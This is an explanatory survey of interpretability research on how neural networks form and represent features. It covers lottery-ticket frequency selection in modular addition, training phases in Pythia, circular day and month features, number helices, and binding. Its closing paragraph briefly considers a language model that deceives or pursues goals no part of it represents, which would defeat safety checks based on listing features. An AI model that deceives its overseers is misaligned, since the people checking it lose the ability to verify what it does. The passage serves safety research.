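If the task determines the features, networks with different random starting weights should learn the same ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined this in a simpler network with 512 neurons, trained on all pairs modulo 23. In every run, the reading and writing vectors of each neuron became waves:

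$$\theta[j] = \alpha \cos(\omega_k j + \phi), \qquad \xi[j] = \beta \cos(\omega_k j + \psi), \qquad \psi = 2\phi.$$

Here $\theta[j]$ is the neuron's weight for the number $j$ as an input, $\xi[j]$ is its weight for $j$ as an answer, and $\omega_k = 2\pi k/23$. Each neuron has a single frequency $k$, and the phase of its output wave is twice the phase of its input wave. All 11 possible frequencies appear among the neurons. Within each frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the individual neurons' errors cancel when the network adds their outputs.

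A neuron's random initial weights determine which frequency it ends up with. These weights contain a little of every frequency, and training makes all of these components grow at once. A component grows faster if it is already large and if its phases are close to satisfying $\psi = 2\phi$. If $D = 2\phi - \psi$ is the mismatch, the growth rate is proportional to $\cos D$, so a mismatch of 60° halves it. Training also steadily reduces the mismatch. The component with the best combination of size and phase outgrows the others and eventually dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

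All frequencies suit the task equally well. Doubling every number modulo 23 keeps all the sums correct, because $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$, but it turns a wave of frequency $k$ into one of frequency $2k$. Other multiples turn any frequency into any other. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, some patterns in the data were stronger than others, so the data determined which ones the network learned first. Here the patterns are equally strong, and small random differences determine which ones the network learns. The same argument applies to the network trained modulo 113. Frequency 14 is no more useful for addition than 15, so the random start or the random selection of training pairs must have determined which five frequencies the network learned.

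The architecture also matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with a single MLP layer learned every possible frequency, about half as many as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers learned only three to eight. Changing the training settings could also lead to different circuits. But some architectural details matter little once a network has trained. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value or the square, it still answered every question correctly. With the cube, its accuracy fell to 3.6%, about the same as guessing. ReLU is the average of $x$ and $|x|$, and in this network the $x$ parts cancel across neurons, so any function that gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output can replace ReLU.

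Language models have no exact symmetry between features, since some distinctions help prediction far more than others. One would therefore expect the useful features to recur from model to model, while their directions depend on the random start. In the earlier worked example, the French feature could form along $(0.6, 0.8)$ or $(-0.8, 0.6)$, depending on the starting weights. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0, so comparing the two networks requires a map from one activation space to the other. Here it is a rotation by 90°:

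$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For real models, researchers estimate such a map by running both models on the same texts and finding the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that bring $A h_1 + b$ as close as possible to $h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two models' activation vectors. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this technique, known as model stitching, on language models of different sizes. Probes and steering vectors from one model still worked in the other after being mapped. Starting from a sparse autoencoder trained on the smaller model cut the compute needed to train one on the larger model by up to half. Some kinds of features transferred better than others, so the two models' features are similar but not identical.

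### Two phases in Pythia

Next-token prediction has no simple solution to compare a network's features with, but researchers can follow the features through training. The Pythia models are useful for this because their developers published 154 checkpoints of each one. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) chose 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B and trained crosscoders on a middle layer. Each item in a crosscoder's dictionary has a vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the item is present there. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect 20 or more items at each checkpoint, and the probes made fewer errors where the vectors were longer.

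Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network and gradually faded during training, which fits the earlier finding that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from random weights. The others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after Pythia had processed roughly 2 billion of its 286 billion training tokens.

The loss had already fallen a long way by then. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with two simple tables, one listing how often each token occurs and the other how often each token follows another. The predictions came to match both tables early in training, and the loss approached the level a model would reach by using the tables alone. They call this the statistical learning phase and the next the feature learning phase. The order makes sense because "the" is a fairly good guess after "of" whatever the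 text is about, and a model can learn this from the previous token alone.

Each feature's direction also changed abruptly at step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to its earlier direction. After that it rotated more slowly, and its final direction still clearly resembled the one it had shortly after step 1,000. Most features that formed lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

More complex features tended to form later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 that a language model had rated for complexity. The order is clearer for specific types of feature. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while *induction* features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features respond when a token has occurred earlier in the text, and they help predict that the same continuation will follow it again.

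The features behind grammatical agreement formed in a similar order. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" formed later. This resembles the staircase property of Dandi and colleagues, in which one learned direction makes the next one learnable. An end-of-phrase feature helps with agreement only if the model already represents whether the subject is plural.

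### From word endings to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked more closely at what the features respond to. They studied checkpoints of Pythia-1B trained on 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement tests rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%.

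They measured a feature's importance by its effect on the model's preference for the correct verb. If the feature contributes to that preference, setting it to zero raises

$$\log P(\text{wrong verb}) - \log P(\text{correct verb}).$$

They estimated this change from gradients at each of three checkpoints, then divided the size of each effect by the sum of the three sizes. The resulting shares show at which checkpoint a feature matters most.

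| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features mostly detect particular word pieces or irregular words such as "woman". Later features cover groups of words and grammatical roles. A model that has seen little text can get some agreement right by treating "-ans" as a sign of a plural, but a feature for plural nouns works for many more sentences. The features kept changing long after accuracy on the agreement test had levelled off at 4 billion tokens, so accuracy on that test did not show that the model was still changing how it solved the task.

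The same trend appeared in OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, shared features replaced ones that worked in only one language. One shared feature responded to relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. By the end of training, the languages written in Latin script shared many of their most important agreement features. Hindi shared mainly features for punctuation and brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a feature useful for English agreement may help little in Hindi.

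Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge involves some judgement. They also found early features harder to interpret, which could make the early model seem less abstract than it is. But the importance scores don't depend on the labels, and they also show that different features matter at different times.

### Three phases in the geometry

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models without identifying any features. They measured how many dimensions the activation vectors effectively occupy. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, the *effective rank* is

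$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two directions with half the variance each give an effective rank of 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 1.4.

The loss fell fairly smoothly in these models, but the effective rank changed in three phases. It dropped sharply during a short warm-up, while the step size was still increasing, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank as the variance concentrated in fewer directions. During the growth phase, the models' predictions came to match how often short sequences of tokens occur in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in the last phase.

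Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that sorts inputs into classes. The phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since tokens differ greatly in frequency and the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. In the small model, training separates the common classes first. By the time it separates the rare classes, no free dimensions are left, so it reuses the directions that are already strong.

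The directions with the most variance in a layer are a poor guide to which features the model needs, because directions with little variance can also be important. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B's activation vectors, accuracy on a four-choice science test hardly changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. Accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below chance, when they kept only those ten.

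### Do the timelines agree?

The two crosscoder studies used different sizes of Pythia, but every size was trained on the same data in the same order, so the studies' results can be compared at the same number of training tokens.

| Tokens seen | Ge and colleagues (160M and 6.9B) | Bayazit and colleagues (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | Items left over from the random start | Agreement near chance |
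| 1 billion | Frequencies of tokens and pairs | Features for word pieces |
| 2 billion | Most lasting features begin to form | |
| 4 billion | Previous-token features forming | Agreement above 90%, features for groups of words |
| 20–200 billion | Most induction features form | |
| 286 billion | End of training | Features for grammatical roles |

The two studies agree well on timing, since the turning point at 2 billion tokens falls between the checkpoint at which Pythia-1B relied on word pieces and the one at which it had learned most grammatical agreement. They differ on the period just before the turning point, when one study finds few lasting features and the other already finds detectors for word pieces. Differences in model size and method could explain this. A detector for a single word piece also needs little more than the identity of the current token, which is all a table of token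 pairs requires.

The three geometric phases are harder to place, because they are defined by changes in the variance and not by the features. The statistical phase is a better match for the warm-up than for the growth phase. Both the statistical and growth phases involve learning how often sequences occur, but the statistical phase concerns single tokens and pairs, while about three quarters of the sequences in the other comparison were at least four tokens long. Ge and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions their dictionary items took up first fell and then rose around the turning point, much as the effective rank does between warm-up and growth. If so, the feature learning phase covers both the growth and the later concentration. This remains a guess until someone applies both measures to the same checkpoints.

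### Networks with features chosen in advance

If features form because they lower the loss, then forcing a network to use other features should usually cost something. *Concept bottleneck models* provide a test. A person lists some concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and labels them in the training images. The first part of the network predicts the concepts, and the second part has to identify the species from those predictions alone:

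$$x \;\to\; (\hat c_1, \hat c_2, \dots, \hat c_k) \;\to\; \hat y.$$

Each concept has its own unit, so people can read the network's reasoning directly and correct it when it gets a concept wrong.

The accuracy of a concept bottleneck model depends on its list of concepts. If two species match on every listed concept, the second part of the model, which predicts the species from the concepts, cannot tell them apart. Koh and colleagues, who popularised these models in 2020, found that theirs graded knee X-rays about as accurately as an unrestricted network. On 200 species of birds, their error rate was about 2 to 7 percentage points higher, depending on how the two parts were trained. Someone also has to label the concepts, which is feasible for wing colours but not for the millions of features that a language model may use.

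Even a named unit may not represent only its concept. The unit for red wings outputs a probability, and the difference between 0.91 and 0.87 can carry information about the species that has nothing to do with wings. If gradient descent trains both parts together, using this extra information lowers the loss. Later studies found that bottleneck models leak information in this way. A designer may also choose concepts that are less convenient for the task. For Othello, a designer would probably have chosen units for black and white, and the rest of the network would then have had to combine them with whose turn it is before it could find the legal moves.

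In 2025, researchers at OpenAI described *weight-sparse transformers*, which they trained with nearly all of the weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This restricts the form of the features, but training determines what they represent. In a model trained on Python code, one small circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It contains a neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones. The researchers did not assign these roles, and the limit on connections made them easy to find. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

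At a fixed size, models with fewer nonzero weights predict text less well, and a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary one. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

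## Features that are not single directions

Under the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature has its own direction. The best-known exceptions are circular features. A network trained only on modular addition places numbers around circles, and language models trained on ordinary text arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in much the same way.

### Seven days on a circle

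Place the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

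Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto the first axis. Other directions give all seven days different projections, but never in calendar order. The projection of a day at angle $\theta$ onto a direction at angle $\phi$ is $\cos(\theta - \phi)$, which rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so it can increase on at most four of the seven steps from one day to the next. If a network instead put the days along a straight line, Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, and adding three days to Saturday would give a point past the end of the line.

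In two dimensions, adding days is a rotation. To add three days, rotate by 3 × 51.4° = 154.3°. Starting from Saturday,

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 \\ 0.78 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is Tuesday. The same matrix adds three days to any other day.

Each day still has its own direction, although position in the week has no single one. For example, a neuron that projects the activation onto Wednesday's direction, subtracts 0.7 and applies ReLU responds only to Wednesday.

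### Circles in language models

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature *reducible* if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The circle of days can't be split in either way. For example, its two coordinates are not independent, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

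Researchers looked for features that span more than one direction by grouping the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders according to how similar their directions were. An autoencoder that represented a circle with only two elements would need both to be active for almost every point on it, so the sparsity penalty favours many elements spread around the circle. When the researchers reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time, they found circles of days and months, in calendar order, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

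They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, even though it also has the circles.

To test whether the circle affects the model's answers, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find it at the token for the day or month. They then moved the activation vector to another day's point on the circle and set the components outside the circle's plane to their average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

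### Numbers on a helix

Numbers differ from days in that they also have a size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation vector for a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as

$$h(a) \approx C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

with the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, and this is a helix with four circles. The circles complement each other. On the circle with period 100, the numbers 62 and 63 are only 3.6° apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The numbers 62 and 72 coincide on the three smaller circles and are 36° apart on the large one.

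They tested the helix on addition in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. While the model worked on a problem with a different first number, they replaced the activation vector at that number with the fitted vector for $a$ and measured how much the score of the answer $a + b$ rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation vector and 6.13 for that vector's first nine principal components. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B also had helical representations.

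The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers, because it did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers by combining their angles on the helix, like turning the hand of a clock. In their account, attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which neurons combine the angles.

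### Whether the model adds on the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating August by half a turn.

Researchers used distributed alignment search to find the parts of the residual stream that held the result, and copied them between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and this kind of swap worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. Copying from the month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from month questions into addition problems gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The directions that carry the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as on the helix, and not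 12. In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of the computation, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

This is compatible with the earlier intervention on the circle, which changed which day the question was about. That should change the answer however the model does the addition. So in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle stores the month given in the question, but the addition happens elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral may work differently.

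### A ring or seven points

A second doubt is whether the circle represents continuous time between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday in Mistral, which suggested that it might. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the days around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

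In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation at the day's token halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction off the circle, computed from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours.

The gaps between days do not seem to represent uncertainty either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near the line from the circle's centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

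The paper concludes that the model has seven separate states, one for each day of the week, that happen to lie in a circle. Days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour could behave differently. Still, the result shows that when a smooth curve is drawn through a few points, the positions between them need not mean anything.

### Position stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a more unusual encoding in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a single activation vector, its hidden state, after each one. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, so the hidden state after reading a sequence had to store every token and its position.

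The smallest networks add up the tokens' vectors, multiplying each successive vector by a smaller number. Suppose token A has the vector $(1, 0)$, token B has $(0, 1)$, and the network multiplies the vector of the second token in the sequence by 0.1.

| Sequence | Hidden state | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A |

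The vectors for "A comes first" and "A comes second" point in the same direction and differ only in length. All four states lie on one line, and the second token alternates along it, so no linear probe can read the second token. To decode it, the network has to identify the first token, subtract that token's vector, and use the small remainder.

Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of replacing tokens in the hidden state. Two were based on distributed alignment search: one assumed a separate subspace for each position, and the other assumed one for each pair of neighbouring positions. The third added the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

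| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had learned the task even though the linear methods failed on them. Larger networks developed a subspace for each position. The small networks may therefore use the magnitude code because they have too few dimensions, and these results don't show that large language models use it.

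### Why text produces circles and curves

Language models represent some groups of words as circles, although training does not directly reward them for doing so. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to how often words occur together. Word2vec-like training captures the strongest components of a table of co-occurrence statistics. If the entries for some words depend only on how far apart the words are in time, so that January goes with March as strongly as June does with August, the components of that table are waves.

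Four seasons are enough to show it. Let the entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = 0.9 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so this wave is a component with strength 0.9. The same wave a season later, $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, is equally strong. The faster wave $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has a strength of only 0.3, and the remaining component is the same for every season. If the word vectors keep the two slow waves, winter lands at $(1, 0)$, spring at $(0, 1)$, summer at $(-1, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -1)$, up to a common scale. The seasons form a circle in calendar order.

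Months have more waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, a wave of frequency $k$ has the amplitude

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}},$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower fall. Slow waves dominate, which gives the circle, and the faster ones add ripples to it. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Because enough waves added together approximate a straight line, a linear probe can still recover the year from this curve. A probe that reads dates accurately is therefore no proof that the model stores dates along a single direction.

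Word vectors trained on Wikipedia had the predicted shapes, with kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of articles discuss. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, activation vectors from prompts such as "The month of the year is" formed a circle for the months and a curve for years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components of the model's activations varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for two dimensions. The proofs cover only word vectors, so the evidence for language models is that their activations resemble the predicted patterns.

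The circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrence statistics for every pair of months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and how often each month occurs with them is enough to recover the order of the months. The gender direction survived a similar deletion for a similar reason. If circles come from the statistics of text, a model can have one without doing any calendar arithmetic, which would explain the circle in GPT-2.

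### Features with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in one sense, because it lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. Their revised hypothesis replaces each direction with a small matrix:

$$h \approx V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + V_3 f_3 + \dots$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and $V_i$ has one column for each number. For an ordinary feature, $V_i$ has a single column.

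This keeps addition and scaling, the two properties to which Olah reduced linearity. In GPT-2, the main component of each group of autoencoder items acted as an intensity that set the circle's radius, so the full shape is more like a cone. The inward movement that Gupta and colleagues found under uncertainty also fits, with the angle representing the day and the radius representing the confidence.

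Existing methods mostly work for these features too. Distributed alignment search can swap activations within a plane as easily as along a line, and the autoencoders led to the circles, although listing the days as separate items omits their order. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or their search missed them. Lee and colleagues list a few other shapes, including a spiral for the periodic table in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights.

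The magnitude code is harder to accommodate because it violates the scaling property. In the example with A and B, making the vector for "A comes second" ten times longer turns it into the vector for "A comes first".

### Which property belongs to which object

A sum of directions has no order. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to one for "capybara", a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara sitting on a duck. Likewise, "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" add up to the same total whichever shape is red. This is the *binding problem*, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* surveys possible solutions.

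The simplest one passes each object through its own matrix before adding:

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ the one below. Let "duck" be $(1, 0)$ and "capybara" be $(0, 1)$, and let $A$ write into the first two of four dimensions and $B$ into the last two. With the duck on top, $r = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, and with the capybara on top, $r = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. The two matrices don't need separate dimensions, since random rotations in a large space would also keep the roles nearly perpendicular. Attention layers do something similar when they pass information from one token through a matrix and add it to another token's residual stream.

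This solution still uses directions, but "duck" now has two of them, $Av$ and $Bv$, where $v$ is its original vector. A sparse autoencoder would list them as separate items. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. Echoes could explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for steering. Suppose a layer adds $Av_{\text{toxic}}$ to a token whenever the previous token was toxic. A probe trained at that token may find $Av_{\text{toxic}}$ and predict toxic text well. If the next word depends more on whether the current token is toxic, subtracting $Av_{\text{toxic}}$ will do little to change that word. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as plausible, but whether real networks behave this way is an open question.

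### Knowledge without a feature

Smith also argues that even if every feature were a direction, a complete list of features might not describe what a network knows. Smith borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something *explicitly* if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something *tacitly* if it behaves in the right way without any such part.

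Smith argues that some knowledge has to be tacit, because otherwise explanation would never end. A chess program may store the board explicitly, but choosing a move from the stored board is nearly the same problem as choosing one from the real board, so at some point a mechanism must act without using another representation. For example, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations gave it a better result. The program then contains the preference, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith uses the example to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and would not expect to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model.

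An explicit variable also doesn't have to correspond to something a person can name from the inputs. A variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step has a clear function, but nobody could identify it from the texts that activate it. An autoencoder can also learn more nameable latents without adding to our understanding, as when it learns one for "French contract" in addition to those for French and legal text.

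Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, did not reject the search for features, since networks clearly represent many things explicitly. The argument matters most for plans to prove a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Finding a direction for deception would be informative, but failing to find one would not show that the model cannot deceive, because a system can pursue a goal that no part of it represents. Bacteria, for example, behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but nothing inside them represents that goal.
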